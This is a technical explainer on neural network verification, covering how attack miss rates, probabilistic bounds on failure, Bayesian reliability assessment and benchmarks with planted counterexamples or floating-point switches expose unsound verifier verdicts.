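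The digit classifier with 1,273 timeouts shows how much this can matter. The images that Tjeng and colleagues' verifier settled included 1,436 violations. PGD had missed 285 of these, so m was 20 percent. If every timeout were also a violation, PGD would have missed 1,558 of 2,709, or 58 percent, and p would rise from 41 to 78 percent.

The direction of the bias isn't obvious. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, while a proof has to close every branch, so safe cases may be more common among the timeouts. But neither PGD nor the verifier's own search could find the violations that do time out, so m is probably higher there. An engineer can look for a trend by sorting the settled cases by how long the verifier took. If the attack missed more of the violations that took longer to settle, the miss rate among the timeouts is probably higher still.

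Calibration can also fail because of how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues suggested training a network whose violations lie where PGD rarely succeeds. A miss rate measured on ordinary networks would be too low for such a network. *SoundnessBench* (2024) goes further and provides networks with planted counterexamples selected to withstand both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. An engineer who calibrated an attack on other violations in one of these networks could measure a miss rate near 0 even though the attack misses every planted counterexample.

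## Can the remaining risk be bounded as a probability?

The chance that a remaining case contains a violation differs from the chance that the system will receive a violating input in use. The property of the spike network from the previous section certainly fails, but the violating inputs fill only 0.025 percent of the region. If the inputs in use are spread evenly across the region, the network fails on one input in 4,000. To bound the chance of a failure in use, an engineer needs the *operating distribution*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system receives in use.

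### The weight of the undecided part

The *weight* of a set of inputs is the probability that an input from the operating distribution falls in it. A verifier that splits the region ends with a proved part, where the system never fails; a violated part, where it always fails; and an undecided part, where it may fail on all, some or none of the inputs. The failure probability is therefore at least the weight of the violated part and at most the combined weight of the violated and undecided parts. Inputs outside the region must also count as undecided.

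In the worked example with c = 0.9, the last cut left 6.25 percent of the region violated and 6.25 percent undecided. If the inputs are spread evenly across the region, the failure probability is between 6.25 and 12.5 percent, and the true value is 10 percent. If inputs near 0 are more common, with a density of 1 − |x|, the probability that an input lies further than a from 0 is (1 − a)². The same verifier run then puts the failure probability between 0.39 and 1.56 percent, and the true value is 1 percent.

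### Sampling inside the undecided part

Suppose the violated part is empty and the undecided part has a weight of 0.06. The failure probability is then at most 6 percent, which is too weak a bound for most purposes. The engineer can tighten it by testing inputs drawn from the operating distribution within the undecided part. If a share q of these inputs fails, n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − q)^n, which equals 5 percent when q is about 3/n. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the 95 percent bound on q is 0.001, and the bound on the overall failure probability is 0.06 × 0.001 = 0.00006. Without the proof, the engineer would need 50,000 draws to get the same bound. If one of the 3,000 draws fails, the overall bound rises to about 0.000095.

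The 95 percent describes the test procedure and means that a system worse than the bound would pass all the tests at most 5 percent of the time (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*).

The proof reduces the number of tests, but not always the number of inputs that the engineer has to collect. About 6 in 100 inputs from the operating distribution fall in the undecided part, so finding 3,000 of them takes about 50,000 inputs. The proof is worthwhile when running a test takes much more time or effort than collecting an input, for example because the test involves a long simulation or a person has to judge the result. If a test is a single run of the network, the engineer can test all 50,000 inputs and get the same bound without the proof. ReLU splits have the further disadvantage that the engineer has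 to run the network on an input to find out which signs it gives to the ReLUs, and that run is already the test.

The weight may be an estimate. If 600 of 10,000 recorded inputs fell in the undecided part, the true weight could be a little above 0.06. Allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error for the weight and the same for q gives upper bounds of 0.065 and 3.7/3,000. Their product, about 0.00008, bounds the remaining risk with 95 percent confidence.

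The inputs that an attack tries do not count as random draws. On the network y = 1.5 − |x|, nearly every run of PGD ends at −1 or 1, so 3,000 failed runs mostly test the same two inputs. An attack's success rate is just as misleading, because following the gradient can lead to violations far more often than random sampling would. Salako and Zhao (2022) state in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that each test case must have the same probability in testing as in real operation. A fuzzer's discovery probability has the same limitation, since it describes only that fuzzer's inputs.

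In *importance sampling*, a tester favours suspicious inputs and then reweights the results, which requires knowing the probability of choosing each input. These probabilities aren't known for PGD, but its counterexamples can still improve the bound. A verifier can try to prove that the property fails throughout a small box around each counterexample. Each success moves weight from the undecided part to the violated part and raises the lower bound.

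### Probabilistic hulls

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the weight bound for inputs with a Gaussian distribution. A *probabilistic hull* is a box whose sides line up with the distribution. Its weight is therefore a product of probabilities, one per input, that a normally distributed variable falls between two limits. A box that extends one standard deviation each way from the mean has a weight of 68 percent for one input, 47 percent for two and 15 percent for five.

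The algorithm sorts boxes into safe, unsafe and unknown ones:

1. Start with a single unknown box that holds more than 99.999 percent of the probability.
2. Take the unknown box with the largest weight and run the network on a sample of inputs from it. Some come from the Gaussian distribution and others are spread evenly over the box.
3. If the sample contains both safe and unsafe outputs, draw more inputs and mostly keep those with outputs near the boundary between the two.
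4. Fit a decision tree to the sample. It cuts the box into smaller ones, with most of the cuts near the boundary.
5. Use CROWN to bound the outputs of each smaller box. Label the box safe if the property holds throughout, unsafe if it fails throughout, and unknown otherwise.
6. Repeat until the unknown boxes have a small enough weight.

The algorithm uses samples only to decide where to cut. It labels the boxes using CROWN's sound bounds, so an unlucky sample can slow it down but cannot make its result wrong. The total weight of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and one minus the total weight of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

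Li and colleagues tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks, with a property that forbids "clear of conflict" as the advisory. They compared it with ProbStar, an earlier tool that follows sets of inputs through a ReLU network. The table converts the results for five of the networks into bounds on the failure probability:

| Network | Failure probability, hulls | Failure probability, ProbStar | Time, hulls | Time, ProbStar |
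|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0–1.53% | 0.28–6.63% | 47 s | 316 s |
| 2-9 | 0.01–4.60% | 0.03–12.04% | 249 s | 747 s |
| 3-1 | 2.79–7.67% | 3.05–8.61% | 190 s | 274 s |
| 4-7 | 2.07–8.66% | 2.08–12.15% | 382 s | 436 s |
| 5-3 | 0–2.66% | 0–4.60% | 81 s | 145 s |

The hulls gave the narrower range on all nine networks. A plain branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side of a box timed out after two hours on every one.

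The hulls improve only the upper bound on the failure probability, since ProbStar's lower bound was at least as high as theirs on every network. If both tools are sound and used the same distribution, an engineer can combine ProbStar's lower bound with the hulls' upper bound, which gives 0.28 to 1.53 percent for network 1-6. The hulls found almost no unsafe probability weight on this network, so the failures that ProbStar proved must lie in the unknown boxes, which is where to look for counterexamples. Failures make up at least 18 percent of the weight there, so about one random draw in five or six from these boxes would be a counterexample.

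In these tests the algorithm stopped once no single unknown box had a weight above 0.00001, so the 1.5 percent left unknown for network 1-6 must consist of at least 1,500 boxes. More weight was left unknown for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, where the limit per box was 0.001. Across four combinations of network and property, the unknown weight was 65, 27, 23 and 8 percent, compared with 72, 83, 55 and 36 percent for ProbStar. A range 65 percentage points wide is of little use by itself. But if 3,000 random draws from those unknown boxes all passed, the boxes would add at most 0.065 percentage points to the failure probability, with 95 percent confidence.

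ProbStar handles only ReLU networks, while the hull method also works with other activation functions. On a version of network 3-6 that uses the smooth function tanh, the hull method reduced the unknown weight to 6.8 percent in 20 minutes, while plain branch and bound still had 22.6 percent after 30 minutes. Li and colleagues name two main weaknesses: CROWN takes up most of the running time, and in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

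### Relaxations tightened by sampling

Sampling can also help a verifier reach a verdict on an undecided case, but the verdict is then no longer certain. The range of inputs that each ReLU can receive determines the lines that CROWN draws around that ReLU. The verifier over-estimates this range, and the error grows from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA, which Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) present in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, instead runs the network on random inputs from the region and takes the lowest and highest value seen at each ReLU.

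They illustrate it on a network with two inputs and four ReLUs whose true outputs range from −33 to 18.9. CROWN bounds the outputs between −42 and 24.3. With ranges taken from 10,000 samples, the bounds tighten to −34.4 and 24.2.

A sampled range can be too narrow, which may make the verdict wrong. For example, y = 0.95 − |x| on [−1, 1] violates the property y > 0 near both ends. If the lowest and highest sampled inputs are −0.9 and 0.9, the two upper lines are (x + 0.9)/2 and (0.9 − x)/2. They add up to 0.9, so the verifier computes y ≥ 0.05 and reports that the property holds, even though y = −0.05 at x = 1.

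Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees against such errors. The weaker one uses a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If n values are sampled at random, the probability that more than a share 1 − R of the region lies below the lowest of them is at most R^n. Being 99 percent confident that this share is at most one in a thousand takes about 4,600 samples, and covering all ReLUs at once takes more. This adds little to plain testing, because an engineer whose network passes 4,600 random tests can already be 99 percent confident that less than a thousandth of the region violates the property.

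The stronger guarantee covers the whole region. It relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to estimate how far the true minimum lies below the sampled one. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest sampled values, PT-LiRPA lowers the minimum by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is the accepted chance of error and a depends on the spacing of the other low values. When the lowest values lie close together, the true minimum is probably not much lower. PT-LiRPA corrects the maximum in the same way. With k neurons, all the ranges are right with a probability of at least 1 − 2kp.

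This formula assumes that the values near the minimum follow a regular pattern. One of the test networks has 45,000 neurons, so 99 percent confidence requires p to be about one in nine million, but the tool draws only 350,000 samples. That is too few to confirm such a small probability directly, so the result depends heavily on the assumed pattern. The formula also counts each neuron once, although the tool estimates new ranges for every subproblem, so a verdict that needed many splits probably deserves less confidence than stated.

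Applying the same statistics directly to the output would be riskier. On the spike network, samples that miss the spike give an estimated minimum of about 0.5, but the true minimum is −1. PT-LiRPA instead samples the inputs of the three ReLUs that form the spike. Those inputs have wide ranges that are easy to estimate from samples, so the relaxation still allows for the spike. But if one neuron in a deeper layer received the whole spike as its input, samples could miss the spike there too.

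Marzari and colleagues built the method into α,β-CROWN and ran it on four competition benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Undecided without sampling | Undecided with sampling | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with bias-field changes | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
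| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA reported that the property holds in all eight previously undecided instances, but there are no exact answers to check these verdicts against. Both versions of the tool found the same number of violations on every benchmark, but this is weak evidence because the tool runs PGD first, and PGD probably found most of them. In a more direct check on one image and a digit classifier, an exact solver computed the range of each of the ten outputs. The PT-LiRPA bounds contained all ten ranges and were tighter than the α-CROWN bounds.

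The 99 percent is the confidence that the verifier's sampled ranges are right, not the share of inputs it meets on which the system works. The verifier samples evenly from the region rather than from the operating distribution, and a wrong verdict could raise the failure probability by as much as the case's full weight. An engineer who uses the weight bound should therefore keep cases decided by sampling separate from the proved ones.

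### Dividing the risk of a whole machine

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose the same division for AI-controlled cars, robots and other machines. They consider whole scenarios, such as everything that happens during a drive. The engineer first proves that the machine is safe in every scenario in a set Ω and then uses statistics to show that the total probability of a failure outside Ω is below a threshold θ.

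Most of the tests would take place in simulation, so a bound on the real risk has to include three errors on top of the risk estimated from the simulated runs:

- the sampling error, because the number of runs is limited
- the system error, because the simulated machine behaves differently from the real one
- the environment error, because the simulated traffic, weather and people differ from the real ones

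The sum of the estimate and the three errors must be below θ. He and colleagues prove that separating out Ω reduces the sampling error but leaves the other two unchanged. Those two errors depend only on scenarios in which the machine fails, and Ω contains none, so enlarging Ω does not reduce the error caused by an inaccurate simulator.

The thresholds that He and colleagues cite are one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle goods and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft. Supporting the aircraft figure with 95 percent confidence would require 3 billion failure-free hours. If the undecided part had a weight of 0.06, 180 million hours would be enough. For 3,000 hours to be enough, its weight could be at most one in a million. The system and environment errors would also have to stay below one in a billion, and more simulated hours cannot reduce them.

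Finding a large Ω is also difficult because scenarios have so many dimensions. He and colleagues suggest describing scenarios by a few meaningful features and verifying those, and they accept that this may leave out some rare situations. If it does, the risk inside Ω is no longer known to be zero, and the engineer must add it to the bound. Their article proposes a research programme, and the value of the division for a real vehicle will depend on how well engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality.

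### How a cautious assessor uses failure-free tests

The bound of 3/n does not account for anything an assessor knows before testing, such as how the developers built the system or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An assessor may be able to defend only a single statement, such as "I am 75 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.00001."

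*Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior that agrees with such a statement and reports the result from the most pessimistic one. Salako and Zhao use this example for a system that has to have a failure probability of at most 0.0001. Two choices make the prior as pessimistic as possible:

- The 75 percent sits at exactly 0.00001, the worst value that the statement allows.
- The other 25 percent sits just above 0.0001. These values miss the requirement, but by so little that the system would still pass many tests.

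After n independent tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is therefore at least

0.75 · (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 · (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 · (1 − 0.0001)^n].

This is 75 percent before testing, 88 percent after 10,000 tests and 95 percent after about 20,500. The bound of 3/n would need 30,000. (The two kinds of 95 percent have different meanings, since the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this particular system.)

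A partial proof helps here too. If the undecided part has a weight of 0.06 and the rest is proved safe, the failure probability within the undecided part is the overall failure probability divided by 0.06. Both limits in the example are divided by 0.06 as well, and the assessor reaches 95 percent after about 1,230 draws from the undecided part.

The most pessimistic prior depends on the question, so Salako and Muhammad (2025) call the conservatism "relative, not absolute" in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They ask how likely a system is to handle its next demands without a failure. If the same system has passed 20,000 tests and now faces 10,000 demands, their formula gives a probability of at least 86.6 percent. The worst prior for this question puts the 25 percent at a failure probability of about 0.000055 per demand. The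 prior from the first question would have given 87.7 percent, which is too optimistic.

#### Tests that succeed or fail together

Tests may not be independent. A car that meets bad weather, for instance, may make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao describe this with two numbers, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that the test after a failure also fails. The tests are independent if λ = x, but if λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first. The probability that all the tests pass is then 1 − x, however many there are, so a thousand successes are no better evidence than one.

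An assessor can rarely rule out completely that tests tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose they give this a probability of 1 percent. The most pessimistic prior assigns this 1 percent to a system that just misses the requirement and has λ = 1. The table shows the resulting confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. In the last column, the assessor's initial 75 percent is the probability that the system has no faults, instead of the probability that its failure probability is at most 0.00001.

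| Failure-free tests | Certainly independent | 1% doubt about independence | 1% doubt, possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |

With a small doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence first rises and then falls as successful tests accumulate. Even a system with a failure probability of 0.00001 would pass 500,000 independent tests less than 1 percent of the time. After so many successes, a pessimist finds it more plausible that something is wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao mention that the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or that the check of the results may miss failures. In their model, a few isolated failures can eventually give more confidence than none, because they show that the tests do not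 all have the same result.

The confidence does not decline in this way if there is good reason to give some probability to the system having no faults, because a fault-free system passes any number of tests. The confidence then approaches θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where θ is the initial probability of no faults, b is the required limit and φ is the probability that the tests are positively correlated. With θ = 0.75 and φ = 0.01, this is 98.7 percent. More tests of the same kind cannot raise the confidence above this value, because they cannot distinguish a fault-free system from a flawed one whose tests all have the same result.

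Salako and Zhao apply this to a reactor protection system, which is simple enough that an assessor might be 70 percent confident that it is fault-free. They do not consider such confidence plausible for the learned software in autonomous vehicles. For a network with a few remaining cases, however, calibrating the attack can give a value for θ, the chance that none of these cases contains a violation. This chance shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows. If each of 100 cases independently has a 99 percent chance of being free of violations, the chance that all 100 are free of them is only 37 percent.

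### When the inputs are not as assumed

All of these bounds on the failure probability require the engineer to know the operating distribution. Errors in the assumed distribution matter most for rare inputs, because there are few data to correct them. Under a Gaussian distribution, an input lies more than four standard deviations from the mean 0.006 percent of the time. Under a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the figure is 0.35 percent. If the undecided part consists of such extreme inputs and the true distribution is Laplace, a Gaussian model could underestimate the part's probability by a factor of about 55.

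The distribution may also change after the tests. If 1 percent of the inputs in use come from conditions that the tests never included, the bound rises from 0.00006 to about 0.01 unless the engineer knows something about these inputs. A proof is more robust than a sample because the property holds in the proved part whatever the distribution. Only new inputs in the undecided part can cause additional failures, and the engineer can count how often such inputs occur. If the share of inputs in the undecided part rises from 6 to 9 percent, the old sample may no longer be representative, but the failure probability is still at most 9 percent plus the weight of any violated part.

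He and colleagues recommend updating the simulator with new data when the environment changes. They expect most aspects of an environment to remain stable for long periods. A software update is more serious because it can change the machine's behaviour everywhere at once, so they call for a new assessment after each one.

If an adversary chooses the inputs, the engineer needs to know whether any violation exists, and the probability that a random input violates the property no longer matters. The spike network fails on one random input in 4,000, but an adversary who knows about the spike can make it fail every time.

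Many systems face both chance events and deliberate attacks, so He and colleagues divide the environment into natural variables, such as the weather, and adversarial ones, such as the actions of a person who tries to defeat the safety measures. They keep the probabilities of the natural variables and set the adversarial ones to their worst values within reasonable limits. The robustness figures for image classifiers already follow this pattern, since the images are drawn at random and an adversary chooses the change to each one. Tjeng and colleagues' range of 14.36 to 30.81 percent for a digit classifier is the weight bound in this setting.

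Sampling can tighten this kind of bound too, but each draw then requires a search for the adversary's best choice, and the search may miss it. If the attack misses at most 20 percent of violations, 3,000 draws without a counterexample limit the share of violated draws to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.00125, compared with 0.001 if it missed none. With an undecided weight of 0.06, the overall bound is 0.000075. If the attack could miss 90 percent, the overall bound would be 0.0006, ten times the figure for ordinary tests.

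## Can the verdicts themselves be wrong?

A pipeline that searches only the undecided part relies on every "holds" verdict being correct. If a verifier wrongly marks a violated region as proved, no attack or random test will search that region, and the bounds from the previous section will be too low. In the example with an undecided weight of 0.06, 3,000 passed tests gave an upper bound of 0.00006 on the failure probability. That bound is valid only if the system never fails in the other 94 percent. If it fails on one in a thousand of the inputs there, the true failure probability is at least 0.00094, about sixteen times the bound.

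A verdict can be wrong even when the algorithm is sound, because the program that implements it can contain mistakes. Comparing verifiers on the same instances exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* describes a case from the 2023 competition in which the verifier Marabou reported every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers as verified. No participant could refute any of these results, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

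### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

The planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* make this comparison unnecessary. Its developers create and hide them through training:

1. They draw 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these, they choose a point near a corner of the region as the planted counterexample.
2. They train the network to misclassify the planted points, but only by a small margin, because a large one makes the points easier for attacks to find.
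3. In the same training run, they attack all 20 inputs with PGD and train the network to classify the points it reaches correctly. They keep reusing the points from the last 300 rounds, since training on new points alone tends to undo earlier corrections.
4. They attack the finished network with much stronger settings and discard every planted counterexample whose region yields a violation.

Steps 2 and 3 both help keep counterexamples hidden. In tests on one type of network, an average of between 5.8 and 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden when both steps were used. The average fell to at most 1.2 without the limit on the margin, and to zero without the reuse of older points.

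The latest version of the benchmark has 26 small networks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived the final attacks. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary instances, so a developer can't assume that every instance is unsafe. On one network with a radius of 0.5, the planted points are on average only 0.00026 from a point that the network classifies correctly.

The developers gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims. The table shows where the others "proved" instances that have a counterexample:

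| Network | Instances with a hidden counterexample | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring windows lie exactly side by side, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they didn't. Its developers have since fixed this. Nobody has found the exact cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the way it works with a commercial solver.

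All the false proofs involve pooling, tanh or transformer layers. No tool made a false claim on the plain ReLU networks, which most verifiers have handled for years. An engineer should therefore be most suspicious of a "holds" verdict when the network contains a layer type that the verifier only recently began to support.

A clean result on this benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems. The benchmark's developers also added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see which ones it would reveal. In one test, the verifier shrank the input region and all its internal bounds. The planted points lie within the outermost 2 percent of the region, so even a small reduction excludes them, yet neither tool made a false claim at reductions below 26 percent. In another test, the verifier randomly discarded some of its new subproblems, and it made no false claims when it discarded less than 38 percent of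 them.

The difficulty of the instances probably explains this. Suppose every split produces two subproblems that the verifier can't prove. If it loses a third of them, an average of 1.33 remain per split, so the list keeps growing and the verifier times out instead of reporting "holds". The list becomes empty only if the verifier loses about half of them. The same bug could easily produce false proofs on simpler networks, where the verifier finishes.

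### Instances that are known to be safe

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* and build instances on which the property holds. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs. For x in [−1, 1], one ReLU receives 0.1 + x and the other 0.1 − x. The two inputs always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the correct label's score is the larger of the two outputs and every other score is 0, the network is robust with a margin of at least 0.1. As in the first worked example, a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately doesn't account for the fixed sum and can't prove the property without more work.

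Another construction computes the exact distance to the nearest counterexample and sets the radius just below it, for example at 99.9 percent of that distance. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances from nine constructions:

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly reported as violated | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
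| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false reports to numerical tolerance. Verifiers accept small errors in their calculations. When the nearest real counterexample lies just outside the region, such an error can produce a false one inside it.

The labels are not all equally certain. Each of the 22 instances with polynomial networks was kept because a search from 50 random starts found no violation. Such a search doesn't prove that none exists, so a "violated" verdict on one of these instances would need a closer look.

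Safe instances cannot reveal a false "holds" verdict, because "holds" is always the right answer for them. Troxell and colleagues therefore also tested instances with a radius slightly above the exact distance, and these tests exposed a serious bug in a popular verifier, which they don't name. In a preliminary step, the verifier checked the wrong labels one after another but returned only the result of the last check. If the image could be mistaken for a 3 but not for a 9, and 9 came last, the verifier returned "holds". Its developers have accepted a fix, so that it returns "holds" only after ruling out every wrong label.

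### Ideal arithmetic and the network in use

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves something about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. A real computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, so 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

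Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hide a switch inside a network that depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. One of their switches adds up 512 ones, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it. If the computer adds from left to right, the result is 512 and the network behaves normally. If it starts with 2^53, each 1 is lost to rounding, the result is 0, and the network gives wrong labels. A verifier that adds from left to right gets an interval that contains only 512, so it misses the wrong labels. Rounding the interval outwards doesn't help, because no rounding error occurs in that order.

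Szász and colleagues built such switches into a digit classifier that gets 98.11 percent of its test images right. When the switch flips, accuracy drops to 0.11 percent. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, and then asked eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to check 100 images on each type of network:

| What flips the switch | Environments where accuracy collapsed | Configurations that missed the switch |
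|---|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Changing the batch size can be enough to change the order. On the same graphics processor and with the same library, PyTorch, the "easy" network failed when it received images one at a time but worked normally on batches of ten.

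Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for networks that always perform their operations in a known order, if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the lowest result. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard, and they don't offer a verifier that does it.

All these networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are normally tiny and matter only where the margin is close to 0. An engineer who trusts the network's origin can leave room for them by having the verifier prove, say, y > 0.001 instead of y > 0. This doesn't protect against a hidden switch, which can turn a rounding difference into any output.

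Rounding errors in a verifier's own calculations can also make its verdict wrong. Szász and colleagues repeated an older attack that exploits such errors, and three of the eight configurations on which they could test it gave wrong verdicts. The attack works only against verifiers that rely on an optimisation solver.

Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, since tools for ordinary software can take rounding into account. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. In one example, the property to verify is that SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. This holds in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

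On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 percent of the examples and an incorrect one for 3 percent, so about one verdict in five was a false proof or a false alarm. The tools also struggled with anything larger than a single layer. The difficulty is partly that the C language leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to each maths library, but supplying the tools with explicit code for these functions hardly helped. For now, an engineer can't rely on software verifiers to show that what was proved about the ideal network also holds for the running one.

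### When a counterexample is not what it seems

A false counterexample does less harm than a false proof, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. But near the boundary, the result of this check depends on the computer. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked whether a counterexample met the specification, which effectively enlarged the region and loosened the property. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another refuted the looser version, and both could count as correct.

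Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie in the region exactly, without any tolerance. The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports and recompute it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on the main processor. They then distinguish three cases:

| Recomputed output, for the property y > 0 | Points for the tool | Can it overturn another tool's proof? |
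|---|---|---|
| y = −0.00003 (violates the property) | 10 | yes |
| y = 0.00003 (violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001) | 10 | no |
| y = 0.003 (doesn't violate it) | −150 | no |

The organisers acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so a different version could put a borderline counterexample in another row. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable, but it still depends on the software. An engineer should instead run each counterexample on the hardware and software that the system will use. A point with y = 0.00003 is worth keeping even if it does not violate the property there, because another batch size might push y below 0.

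The 150-point penalty also affects how reliable the tools need to be. A correct answer scores 10 points, so giving an uncertain answer raises the score on average if the tool is right more than 94 percent of the time. The threshold is lower for false proofs, since some may go undetected. That error rate is tolerable in a competition, but 6 wrong proofs in 100 would make the weight bound nearly useless.

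A counterexample can also be mathematically valid but show no real mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, give the example of a handwritten 0 that looks a little like a 6. After a small change, the network reads it as a 6, and a person might well agree. They used α,β-CROWN to find counterexamples for six networks and used a group of other classifiers in place of a human judge. A counterexample counted as justifiable if about 30 percent of the group gave it the same label as the network.

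On one digit network, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9 percent) were justifiable by this test, as were 12 of 615 (1.95 percent) on one network for colour photographs. The counts for all six networks give 5.7 percent for digits and 3.4 percent for photographs. The authors then looked through the counterexamples for the first network of each kind themselves and found that the group had been too strict. Their corrections raise the share of justifiable counterexamples to 11 percent for the digits and 5.7 percent for the photographs. The paper states 12.86 percent for the digits, which doesn't match its counts.

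Finding such an image rarely means that the network is fine. Afzal and colleagues also set the verifier to accept any label that the group had given the original image and to search only for other mistakes. On the digit network, the number of justifiable counterexamples fell from 79 to 22. But the verifier could prove only 13 more images robust, because for most of the rest it found a different counterexample with a label that nobody would accept. So when a search produces an ambiguous image, it makes sense to exclude that label and search again before dismissing the case.

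### Which checks of the proved part are worth their cost

Random tests of the proved part require the least effort, but they cannot replace trust in the verifier. To limit the risk from wrong proofs to the 0.00006 in the earlier example, an engineer would need about 47,000 passed tests in the proved part. With the 3,000 tests in the undecided part, the total is about 50,000, the same number the engineer would need without any proof.

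Attacking the proved cases is a better use of the same computing time than random testing, because it can find violations that random tests would miss. An attack takes only seconds per case, and a single success reveals a bug that may affect many other verdicts. But these attacks would have missed the false proofs in *SoundnessBench*, where stronger attacks had already failed to find the counterexamples.

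Sampling can catch more errors if the engineer compares internal values as well as outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results stay within its computed bounds. If the verifier computes bounds of 0 and 0.4 for a unit's value and a sample gives 0.6, the bounds are wrong, even if the property holds on that sample. This check would probably have revealed the pooling bug without a counterexample. It needs only a few extra runs of the network, so every verifier could include it. It doesn't catch mistakes in how a verifier combines correct bounds, such as returning only the result for the last label, and it didn't prevent ACT's incorrect answers in 2026.

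A second verifier can catch those mistakes, provided that it doesn't share code with the first. NeuralSAT, for example, would have confirmed all ten of α,β-CROWN's false proofs in the table. The engineer can check a random sample instead of repeating every proof. If an independent verifier confirms all 300 "holds" verdicts in a random sample, at most about 1 percent of all such verdicts are wrong, with 95 percent confidence, unless both tools make the same mistakes. A timeout by the second verifier doesn't count as confirmation, and leaving those cases out would bias the sample towards easy proofs. For an unusual architecture, the engineer can also train a small network of the same type with planted counterexamples and see whether the verifier still returns "holds".

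Some verifiers can write out a proof that a separate program checks. The engineer then has to trust only the checker, which examines the actual verdict instead of a sample. But *SoundnessBench* points out that this works only for the verifier that produces the proofs, so an engineer may have to give up a faster tool to get them. That is most likely to be worthwhile for a small network whose failure could kill people.

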